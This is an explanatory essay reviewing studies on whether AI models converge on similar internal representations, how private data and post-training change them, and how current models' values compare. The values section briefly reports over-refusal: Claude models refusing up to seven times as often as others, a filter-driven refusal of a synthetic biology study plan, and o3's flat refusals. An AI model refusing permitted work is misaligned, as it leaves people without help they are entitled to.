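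The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If the models are unrelated, model B's *k* neighbours are a random draw from the other *n* − 1 inputs, so the expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1), the probability that each is also one of model A's. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01, whatever the models' width. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported was low but far above chance.

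Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models allow 1,024 comparisons, and two 80-layer models allow 6,400. With more comparisons, the best score tends to be higher by chance, although the increase is slow, at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models out of noise and found that the best CKA between them was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

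Their remedy, permutation calibration, estimates the baseline from the models themselves:

1. Compute the score that the study will report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model so that captions no longer match their images, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Compute the reported score again, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat with a few hundred different shuffles.
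4. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold *τ* that marks the top 5%.
5. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), where *s* is the real score, or 0 if *s* falls below *τ*.

For example, with an invented threshold of 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 falls to 0.25, while with an invented threshold of 0.02, a raw neighbour score of 0.16 falls only to 0.14. A perfect similarity score stays at 1.

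### Local neighbourhoods

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models, using 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 captioned images. Across the 204 pairs, they measured the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability. With raw CKA as the similarity measure, the correlation was 0.86, much as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but after calibration it was 0.45. They also measured how well a rotation can align one representation with the other, though for only 48 of the pairs, and calibration reduced that correlation from 0.89 to 0.39. With the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

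They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, or which inputs are close to each other, but not on a common global layout. A version of CKA that responds mostly to short distances also showed no alignment after calibration, so the distances between nearby inputs did not match across models either. They called the revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic claim, since two models with identical layouts would also have identical neighbourhoods.

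All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the calibrated evidence doesn't show that the global layouts are unrelated. Calibration mostly removed the trend behind the convergence claim, the tendency of more capable models to have more similar layouts, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 isn't negligible.

### Larger samples and finer distinctions

The local result is also open to doubt, because among only 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With *k* = 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 candidates to 0.008 among 15 million. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

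They give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score held steady. The six-word example showed the same pattern, with the models agreeing about categories at *k* = 2 but about nothing at *k* = 1. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original evidence for both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypotheses concerned fairly coarse structure.

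Scores for text paired with video or audio fell in the same way. Scores stayed much higher when both models worked with the same kind of data. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. These pairs still differed on 38% to 65% of an input's closest neighbours, even though one pair was two sizes of the same language model, OpenLLaMA.

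Koepke and colleagues tested whether vision and language models disagree because captions leave out too much. They wrote captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models was then 83 to 92% of that between two vision models, as measured by CKA, which mainly reflects the broadest directions of variation. It was only 51 to 58% on a stricter measure, which ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two rankings. Vision models arranged fine detail consistently with one another, as did language models, but the two kinds of model arranged it differently.

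Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer models. They added recent releases, for a total of 55 language models, and plotted each model's agreement with a vision model against its results on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Agreement levelled off, and the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones worse than guessing the newer models' average would have. This was also true of models without post-training, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. The trend partly continued on two older measures that are closer to plain text prediction. The vision model stayed the same throughout, so better vision models might yet reveal more agreement.

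Much of what distinguishes companies' private data is fine detail, such as how one industry handles exceptions to its rules or which step of a laboratory protocol tends to fail. If training on such data changed how a model represents drug trials, a test on 1,024 Wikipedia captions would probably not detect the change.

### Relations and distances

Another revision concerns how Gröger and colleagues compared local and global similarity. Their local score compared which items were neighbours, whereas their global scores compared numerical similarities, so a difference between the results could come from the scale or from the use of numbers. To separate the two, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations: relations or distances, each at a local or a global scale.

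For global relations they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all inputs into one network with the least total length and no loops. With *n* inputs the tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. Some of the links have to connect distant clusters, so the tree carries information that reaches beyond each input's neighbourhood. To add distances, they multiplied each shared link or neighbour by a weight

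exp(−|log *D*_A − log *D*_B| / *τ*),

where *D*_A and *D*_B are the two models' distances for that pair of inputs, adjusted for overall scale. In this formula, *τ* sets how much mismatch the score tolerates. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1, 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and practically zero at *τ* = 0.01.

On the same 204 pairs of models, You and colleagues found that relations became more alike with model size at both the local and global scales, even after calibration. Requiring distances to match reduced both scores to a similar degree. At *τ* = 0.1, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score 35%. At the stricter *τ* = 0.01, each kept less than 6%. Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter weight lowers the score of any imperfect match. But the upward trend with model size also flattened, which is stronger evidence that models converge much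 less on how far apart things are than on which things are related. Comparisons between video and text models showed the same pattern.

### The lattice of criteria

Shi and colleagues offered an explanation for these conflicting conclusions in October 2026. Their Lattice Representation Hypothesis orders the tests by strictness. One test is stricter than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The tests form a lattice rather than a single ranking because some of them can't be compared this way. For example, two models can share all their nearest neighbours but have different spanning trees, or the reverse.

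| What two models must share, strictest first | Where it appears in the debate |
|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | The idealised proof of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, up to a common scale | CKA, as used by Gröger and colleagues |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | No team's main test |
| Each input's *k* nearest neighbours | The main evidence of Huh and colleagues, and the tests of Koepke and colleagues at several scales |
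| The minimum spanning tree (on a separate branch from neighbours) | The global test of You and colleagues |

The Platonic hypothesis is at the top of this order, but the evidence for it comes from near the bottom. Shi and colleagues also reran parts of the other studies and found that several conclusions were weaker.

The spanning tree is less global than it looks. Every such tree links each input to its single nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. This helps explain why the tree score and the neighbour score correlated at 0.968 across model pairs. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. It is still unclear whether they match more often in larger models.

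The CKA trend may have disappeared partly because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores. When a study calibrates the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold. If that threshold rises with model size faster than the real score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In Meta's first LLaMA family, calibration changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues calibrated at a fixed middle layer or at the last layer, the trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested, though two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

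Cutting off extreme values in the representations, which Huh and colleagues did before any of these steps, had an even larger effect. With the cut, the correlation between model size and similarity at a middle layer of the BLOOMZ family was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When Shi and colleagues skipped the cut and only scaled each representation to the same length, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. This is one family at one depth, but it means that even the neighbour trend, which had survived calibration, can depend on how researchers clean the representations.

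The theory also fails in some cases. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple model, two learners with different training objectives end up with all distances in the same order but with different values. In image networks trained on 500,000 pictures, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of learners with different objectives. Companies' models differ in objective as well as in data, especially after post-training, so such results count against assuming that their representations must match.

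### Evidence from language models alone

Much of this evidence compares vision models with language models, whereas rival chatbots are both trained mainly on text. In one way this strengthens the case for convergence, because images and captions differ far more than two companies' document collections do, yet vision and language models still represent broad categories similarly. Two language models' representations should be at least that similar unless later training makes them diverge.

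Direct comparisons of language models show closer agreement. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of photographs showing the same kind of object, and the models ranked the photographs' similarity in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across model families. Shi and colleagues measured how quickly neighbour scores fall as the collection of inputs grows. Each doubling of the collection lowered the median score by about a third for a vision model paired with a language model, about 14% for two vision models, and under 1% for copies of one language model that started from different random numbers.

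We can't tell from these results how much of the similarity comes from modeling the same world and how much from training on the same data. The copies in the last comparison were trained on the same text, and public language models generally train on much the same web data. Koepke and colleagues say broad agreement on categories is to be expected when models train on overlapping internet data.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, give a reason to expect models to form similar representations even when they share no training text. They generated pairs of artificial languages from grammars with four levels of rules. The two languages in a pair had the same upper-level rules, which stand for meaning, but different lower-level rules and no words in common. A sentence and its translation therefore shared only their abstract structure.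 The researchers trained a separate eight-layer model on each language and compared the two models' representations of translated sentences.

Similarity was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. It was higher when the languages shared more levels of rules. Doshi and colleagues explain this by the best way to predict the next word in such a language, which is to work upwards from the words to their abstract structure, then downwards from that structure to the next word. The middle layers therefore hold what the languages share. The match is never perfect, because the model must also carry word-level details forward.

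This supports the convergence side because separate documents, and even separate vocabularies, need not produce separate representations. But the researchers built the shared deep structure into the artificial languages. Whether one company's airline operations records and another's clinical data share as much structure is an empirical question. The theory also predicts weaker similarity when models have seen too little data to learn the upper-level rules, which could apply to small, specialised collections. It covers only next-word prediction, whereas much of the newest private data enters training through reinforcement learning.

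### Closed models

Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models, which matter most for the question. CKA and the neighbour score both require a model's internal numbers for every input, and calibrating a best match requires them for every layer. The 12 language models used by Gröger et al. and You et al. come from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. All date from 2023 or earlier, before most of the shift towards reinforcement learning and private practice tasks. Koepke et al. examined 55 models, including newer ones, but such studies can only use open-weight models.

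Companies could allow the comparison without publishing their weights. The neighbour score requires only a list of each input's closest neighbours, so for 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, a company would disclose 10,240 entries per layer. CKA requires a table of the similarities between inputs. An auditor who received both from two companies, for the same inputs, could compute the two scores and do so again with each new release. To detect an effect of private data, the auditor would need inputs from the fields where that data is concentrated, and enough of them to test fine distinctions as well as broad categories.

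## Does different data produce different internals?

Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of their data, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training method. To isolate it, researchers have to train models themselves and change only the training data. A few have done so, with models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

### Controlled overlap

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models and controlled how much training data each pair shared. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, which was ResNet-18 (an image classifier), a variational autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs images) or nanoGPT (a small language model). For each dataset, they trained ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models from different random starting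 points and measured each pair's similarity with CKA.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained two image models on the same classes, using training sets of equal size that shared a proportion *α* of their images. For the language models, they split one body of text into 80 blocks and divided these between the two models. As *α* rose from 0 to 1, CKA also rose, both on inputs like the training data and on unfamiliar ones. They attributed a few exceptions in the autoencoder's results to its small capacity.

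Even at *α* = 0, both training sets come from the same source, so the experiment probably overstates the effect that unshared documents alone would have on models trained on trillions of tokens.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the kind of data, counting each class of image or collection of text as a separate task. They gave each language model up to three collections, from sources such as Shakespeare, simple stories and computer code, and varied how many the two models shared. Data overlap and task overlap rose together, and CKA generally rose with them. The exceptions were ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets with many classes. On familiar images, these models became less alike as they shared more classes. Li and colleagues suggest that these models' features were more spread out, but CKA ignores overall scale, so a wider spread alone can't explain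 the drop.

To separate tasks from data, they made a set of pictures that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. Both networks in a pair saw identical pictures, and only the labels differed:

- With no task overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit.
- With partial overlap, each learned two attributes and they had one in common.
- With full overlap, both learned shape, digit and colour.

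CKA rose with task overlap here too. The case resembles two laboratories that buy the same invoices but reward their models for different things.

Li and colleagues compared the three experiments using mutual information, which measures how much one learns about a pair's CKA score from knowing its overlap. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both varied together. Mutual information reflects how predictable an effect is, so a large but noisy effect could score low. The task figure also comes from one artificial dataset and one architecture, while the other two are averages over all three architectures. The ranking is suggestive, but I would not rely on it heavily.

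Width and depth stayed fixed, so the known effects of model size on CKA can't explain the trends. But in the task-only experiment, the number of labels grew with the overlap, from 8 or 10 to 800, which may explain part of that trend. A network trained to distinguish 800 classes probably spreads its representations along more directions. By the formula of Shi and colleagues, this raises the score that unrelated representations would get by chance. The data-overlap experiment kept the number of classes constant, so this effect is less likely to explain its trend.

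### Models with no text in common

Models trained on different languages can still be similar inside, which suggests that reading the same documents is not the main reason models are alike. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compares models from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language. The researchers gave pairs of models translations of the same sentences and used CKA to measure how similar their internal representations were. Across 36 pairs of languages, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled one model's sentences so that they no longer matched their translations. English made up at most 0.1% of the other languages' training text, which the researchers consider too little to explain the result.

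Similarity, measured by CKA, rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on more data were also larger (125 million parameters against 39 million), but similarity also rose from 5 to 10 megabytes and from 100 to 1,000, where model size stayed the same. Five models of about a billion parameters, built by different research groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, were also similar, with an average CKA of 0.71, against 0.18 after shuffling.

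High CKA might reflect broad similarities that neither model uses. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted a rotation that maps one model's representations onto another's, and tested whether the second model could use the result. They took the English model's representation of a country's name from a sentence about that country's capital, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model as it completed a sentence about a different country. In 85% of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the first country's capital. Inserting random numbers with similar statistics had this effect about half the time, and inserting the German model's own representation of the first country had it 98% of the time.

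Models therefore don't need shared documents to develop representations compatible enough to exchange. The result is weaker evidence about data that differs in kind, because German and English text describe much the same world. Similarity was lower for languages that differ more, at 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Comparing individual words instead of whole sentences also lowered it, to an average CKA of 0.38, although chance was then only 0.03. The rotation picked the right translation 89% of the time from the test sentences alone, but 78% of the time when the pool also included the sentences used to fit the rotation. This resembles Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement falls as the collection grows.

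### The difference that chance alone produces

Two models trained on identical data also come out different, so a data effect has to exceed that baseline. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* measured it for predictions. The study used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and compared runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Its measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

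KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)],

where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities that two models give to *s* as the next token. It is 0 when the models agree exactly and grows as they come apart.

The runs agreed most around step 256, when they had learned little more than how common each word is. As they began to use context, they diverged until about step 2,000, even though each was getting better at predicting the text. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest models ended with about as much disagreement as they had started with.

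Private data contains many of the rarer words on which such runs tend to disagree, including drug names, part numbers and a firm's own abbreviations. Baseline disagreement is therefore high on the same words where an effect of private data would likely appear.

Evidence about internals is more limited. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale organisation in four runs of a small model, though parts of it developed differently. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) identified directions in one Pythia run's representations that correspond to sentiment, names and the size of numbers. Adding these directions to other runs' representations disturbed predictions more than adding them to the original run's. Two runs on the same data can therefore share an arrangement but encode it in different numbers.

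### Adding one new source

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) compared a deliberate change in data with this kind of baseline. They trained 40 language models with the same architecture and recipe, each with 310 million parameters. They trained some only on English and the others on English plus one of eight other languages.

To compare an English-only model with a bilingual one, they first rotated one model's representations to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each lay along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective. A wedding dress, for instance, might lie nearer to red in one model and nearer to white in another. The score was

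Δ = *D*(English, bilingual) − *D*(English, English with another seed),

where *D* is the average disagreement about the concepts' positions. A positive Δ means that the second language changed more than a new seed did.

Δ was positive in all 32 comparisons, which covered eight languages under four sets of conditions. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median Δ was 0.16 with the same English documents and 0.18 with different ones, and this choice had no consistent effect across all the comparisons. As expected from the bookkeeping example, adding a different kind of text changed the representations, but replacing documents with others of the same kind made little systematic difference.

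The concepts' nearest neighbours changed much less. Disagreement about each concept's 25 closest neighbours exceeded the seed baseline by only 0.015 on average (standard deviation 0.016). The second language moved concepts along particular contrasts but had little effect on which concepts were close together. This fits the finding by You and colleagues that models agree more about relations than about distances.

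The second language took up a large share of each bilingual model's training, half of the steps. Each bilingual condition had only one run, so part of any single language's result may be due to chance. *Double Trouble* measured only internal positions, so it doesn't show whether the models would write anything different about wedding dresses.

### How far post-training moves a model

Much private data enters a model only after pretraining, when web data has already shaped its representations. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after later training. Reinforcement learning (RL) left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 RL steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged.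 In one test, about 60% of the weights that changed in one RL run also changed in a run with a different random seed, compared with the 37% expected by chance. Runs on different training data also changed more of the same weights than expected by chance.

Some of this is a rounding effect. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that bfloat16, a number format commonly used in training, is too coarse to register many of RL's small updates. In a finer format, RL changed weights throughout the model and performance was the same.

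They also compared the models' representations. They trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B on a new task, some with RL and some with supervised fine-tuning, and chose copies that had reached similar accuracy. On Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the task, similarity to the original model, measured with a neighbour-based version of CKA, was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to RL training a model on its own answers. In an invented example, a model answers a question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 30% of the time, and wrongly 10% of the time. If the grader rewards only correctness, the smallest change that earns full reward is to drop the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the styles, which gives 67% A and 33% B. Fine-tuning on examples from an expert who always writes in style B pushes the model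 towards 100% B. Both models would then always be right, but the KL divergence from the original would be log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, after RL and log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, after fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, for a simplified class of models and a reward of either 0 or 1, RL ends at the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. Real networks don't generally belong to that class, but an experiment supports the explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers kept it close to the original, as RL did, while training on fixed examples of right and wrong answers moved it further away, as supervised fine-tuning did.

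If this holds at scale, two laboratories that start from similar pretrained models and reward only correct answers should end up with models whose internals are fairly similar, while training on the writing of different experts could make the internals very different. Sutskever's argument that models start to differ in RL would then be weaker for representations than for behaviour. However, this depends on the grader, because a rubric that also scores style, or that rewards an assistant for questioning every doubtful invoice, rewards changes other than fewer errors.

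*PRISM* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast in open-weight models of 3 billion to 24 billion parameters. It added a stage called mid-training, in which a pretrained model continues to predict text but from a smaller, selected collection, in this case about 27 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics, code and science. In the three models tested, CKA between the versions before and after RL stayed above 0.998 at every layer. Mid-training lowered CKA to 0.63, 0.41 and 0.71 at each model's most affected layer. The tests used only 200 inputs at a time, which inflates CKA for wide models, but the low scores after mid-training show that CKA could still fall well below 1 in these tests.

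A near-perfect CKA can hide important changes. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1, RL raised the pass rate on a set of mathematics problems from 43% to 65% while CKA barely changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine finer structure. Of the features active before or after RL, about 28% were active only before or only after, and individual features drifted most in the last layers. The 28% is a rough figure because the autoencoder failed to capture about half of the variation in the representations even before RL.

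Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always move representations far. For OLMo2-32B, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that CKA with the base model stayed above 0.98 through most layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. Shenfeld and colleagues' much lower figure can also be right, because it comes from a different model and a measure based only on close neighbours, whereas ordinary CKA mainly reflects broad structure.

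PRISM also compared two data mixtures for mid-training IBM's Granite 3.3 model, one that emphasised mathematics and code and another that added science. The two mixtures moved the model almost equally far from its original weights, but in different directions. The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Some of the difference in direction may be chance, since two runs on the same mixture would also differ.

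The effect on ability was clearer. After identical RL on mathematics and code, the version whose mid-training included science scored 52.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the other scored 35.5%. Changing the RL data typically moved a model's average score by less than 2 points. A company's private text may therefore affect its model more when used in mid-training than when turned into RL tasks.

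Much of the recent spending on private data goes to environments for RL, the training stage that these experiments suggest changes representations least. But *PRISM* used fewer than 1,000 steps of RL on public tasks, and leading companies use far more steps on a wider range of tasks.

### Same tasks, different data

Rival laboratories increasingly train models for the same jobs, such as programming and office work, on documents they don't share. Li and colleagues' results suggest that shared tasks could offset some of the divergence that separate data would cause, but none of their experiments tested that combination directly. When they kept the tasks the same and varied the data, both training sets came from one source, and when they used different kinds of data, the tasks differed too.

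The monolingual models come closest. They were all trained to predict text, each in a different language, and they developed similar broad structure. In the bilingual models, neighbourhoods hardly changed, but there were shifts along particular contrasts that depended on the added text. This may be the effect that different data has on models that share a task. I expect something similar if two companies train accounting agents on different clients' records. Their models would probably group transactions in similar ways but could differ in how suspicious they rate each one. This is a guess, and it assumes that the companies' graders reward the same behaviour.

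Starting on similar data may also keep models alike. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial grammar. Some saw only one part of the grammar at first, and their representations ended up more similar across random seeds than those of models trained on the whole grammar throughout. Companies' models also start with much the same web text, but unlike the partial grammar, that text is hardly a simplified part of the later training data.

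### A decisive experiment

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses two public collections of models that contain parts of the necessary experiment. PolyPythias includes ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differ only in their random seed. DataDecide includes 25 one-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and training settings but different mixtures of data. Neither collection covers training after pretraining, and because they use different models, the variation between seeds in PolyPythias can't serve as a baseline for the differences between models in DataDecide.

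A better test would hold fixed the architecture, size, tokenizer, amount of training and a common body of web text. It would then vary the specialised documents and the tasks separately:

| Specialised documents | Same tasks and graders | Different tasks or graders |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents | Seed baseline | Effect of tasks alone |
| Different documents of the same kind | Effect of not sharing data | Unshared data and different tasks |
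| Different kinds of document | Rivals that train for the same jobs | Rivals that specialise |

Each cell would need several pairs of runs. The effect of a condition would be

*S*_baseline − *S*_condition,

where each *S* is the average calibrated similarity between two runs. A floor would help in interpreting the size of that effect. *Lost but not erased* (2026) supplies both limits for speech models. Its ceiling comes from separate models trained on the same language, and its floor from models whose training data comes from separate domains with no overlap. The floor can be above zero because the models still perform the same kind of task.

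The experimenters would have to compare fixed layers and test many inputs from the specialised fields. They should also vary the share of specialised data, because data that makes up half of training, as in the bilingual models, may have effects that data making up 1% doesn't. Adding the same material during mid-training in some runs and during RL in others would test whether the stage matters as much as PRISM suggests.

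The most informative cell covers rivals that train for the same jobs on different kinds of document. If its gap from the seed baseline shrank towards zero as the models grew, different data would not be enough to keep capable models' representations apart. If the gap held steady or widened, the result would be consistent with the premise, and the size of the gap at each share of specialised data would indicate how much private material a company needs to make its model's representations distinctive.

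## How alike are the values and habits of current models?

Anyone can put the same question to several models and compare the answers, even though outsiders can't examine the representations inside closed models. Some studies that do this find that leading models share one narrow set of values, while others find that each company's models have a recognisable character. Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure values.

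### Ways of measuring a model's values

The simplest way to compare models' values is to give them a questionnaire from social science and note which options they pick. The best known is the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's moral beliefs in about 100 countries since 1981.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how stable such answers are. They gave models from five companies 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered, then changed only the layout by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A gap between two companies' models as large as a cultural difference could therefore come from the layout of the questions, unless the layout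 shifts both models in the same way. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 World Values Survey items in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model.

A second method forces the model to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and allowed only the reply "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. From thousands of choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more the model favours it. In their formula, the probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is

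*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ*² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

The formula treats consistency as strength of preference. If a model picks *x* 95% of the time, the fraction in the formula is about 1.64, whether the model strongly prefers *x* or only breaks ties reliably in its favor. Someone who doesn't care whether they get tea or coffee but always says "tea" would appear to strongly prefer tea. Khan and colleagues report that high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent.

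Refusals also cause trouble for this method. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* excludes them when it uses forced choices to rank people, companies and countries. If a model declines most comparisons between politicians, its ranking rests on the few it answered, which may be unusual. Counting a refusal as a value judgment can also mislead. Claude 4 Opus once refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology because Anthropic had added a separate filter for biological risks to that model, so a researcher who scored the refusal as caution would be measuring the filter.

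The third method is to observe what models do in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) extracted 3,307 distinct values, such as "historical accuracy" and "elderly welfare", from Claude's answers in 700,000 anonymised conversations. This method avoids artificial questions, but the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task. For example, Claude mentions "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when people ask about relationships. Two models with identical dispositions would therefore seem to have different values if one served mostly programmers and the other mostly people seeking relationship advice. The logs are also private. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares Claude models using 300,000 real conversations, but outsiders can't add ChatGPT's logs to the comparison.

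### Twelve models in value conflicts

The largest comparison between companies combines constructed conflicts with free-form answers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specifications, companies' written statements of how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values and had three models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also generated versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. This produced more than 410,000 requests, and they kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently distinct.

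One request was about whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for prices based on equity, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

To score such answers, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale of possible responses to each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). It then placed the answers of twelve models on the scale. For a request *x*, disagreement was

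*D*(*x*) = max [ SD(scores on value 1), SD(scores on value 2) ],

where SD is the standard deviation across models. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. An even split between scores of 2 and 5 gives exactly 1.5. A single model at 0 with the other eleven at 6 gives 1.66, so one eccentric model can be enough.

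At least two of the twelve models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, or about 73%. This rate can be high even if each pair of models rarely differs, because twelve models form 66 pairs. If each pair differed on only 2% of scenarios, independently of the others, at least one pair would still differ on 74% of them. Real disagreements cluster, so the typical rate per pair is probably higher than 2%, but we can't tell how much higher from the 73% figure. The rate of larger splits is more informative. Some models favoured a value that others opposed in more than 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total. All these scenarios were written to provoke conflict, and ordinary requests presumably divide models much less often.

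Zhang, Sleight and colleagues then looked at which values each model expressed in the scenarios with high disagreement, sorted into 26 categories.

| Company | Models tested | Values expressed more often | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity | Refused most often, usually with reasons and alternatives |
| OpenAI | 5 | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence | o3 gave the most flat refusals |
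| Google | 1 | Emotional depth, critical thinking | Sometimes answered requests that most others declined |
| xAI | 1 | Emotional depth, critical thinking | Grok 4 departed from the majority most often |

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report in their summary that Claude models refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models. But the models shared some firm limits, since all of them refused more often when a request raised a risk of child grooming.

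These descriptions probably exaggerate the differences between the models. Claude 4 Opus identified the values that distinguished each model from the others, so values that all twelve shared tended to be left out. The list of values came from Claude's own conversations, and a different judge might have scored the answers differently. When three models judged whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's specification, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Google and xAI each had only one model in the test, so its results can't separate traits common to a company's models from traits of one release.

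Models from the same company also disagreed with each other. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 21,953 scenarios in which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least three points apart. Knowing which company made a model helps predict only some of its leanings. There was no clear company pattern for business effectiveness, personal growth and wellbeing, or social equity, although some models expressed one of these values 4.5 times as often as others.

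### Company and country on the values map

*The Economist* reached a similar result in June 2026 by placing 25 models on the World Values Survey's usual map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which focus on basic collective needs, to self-expression values. According to the summary in *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), most models were in the self-expression half, far from most countries' populations but also far from one another.

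Neither a model's company nor its country explained its position well. GPT-4o, from the US, and DeepSeek R1, from China, had nearly the same position. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were also close to each other, and were the furthest towards self-expression. DeepSeek R1 and the later DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. xAI's Grok was alone at the traditional end.

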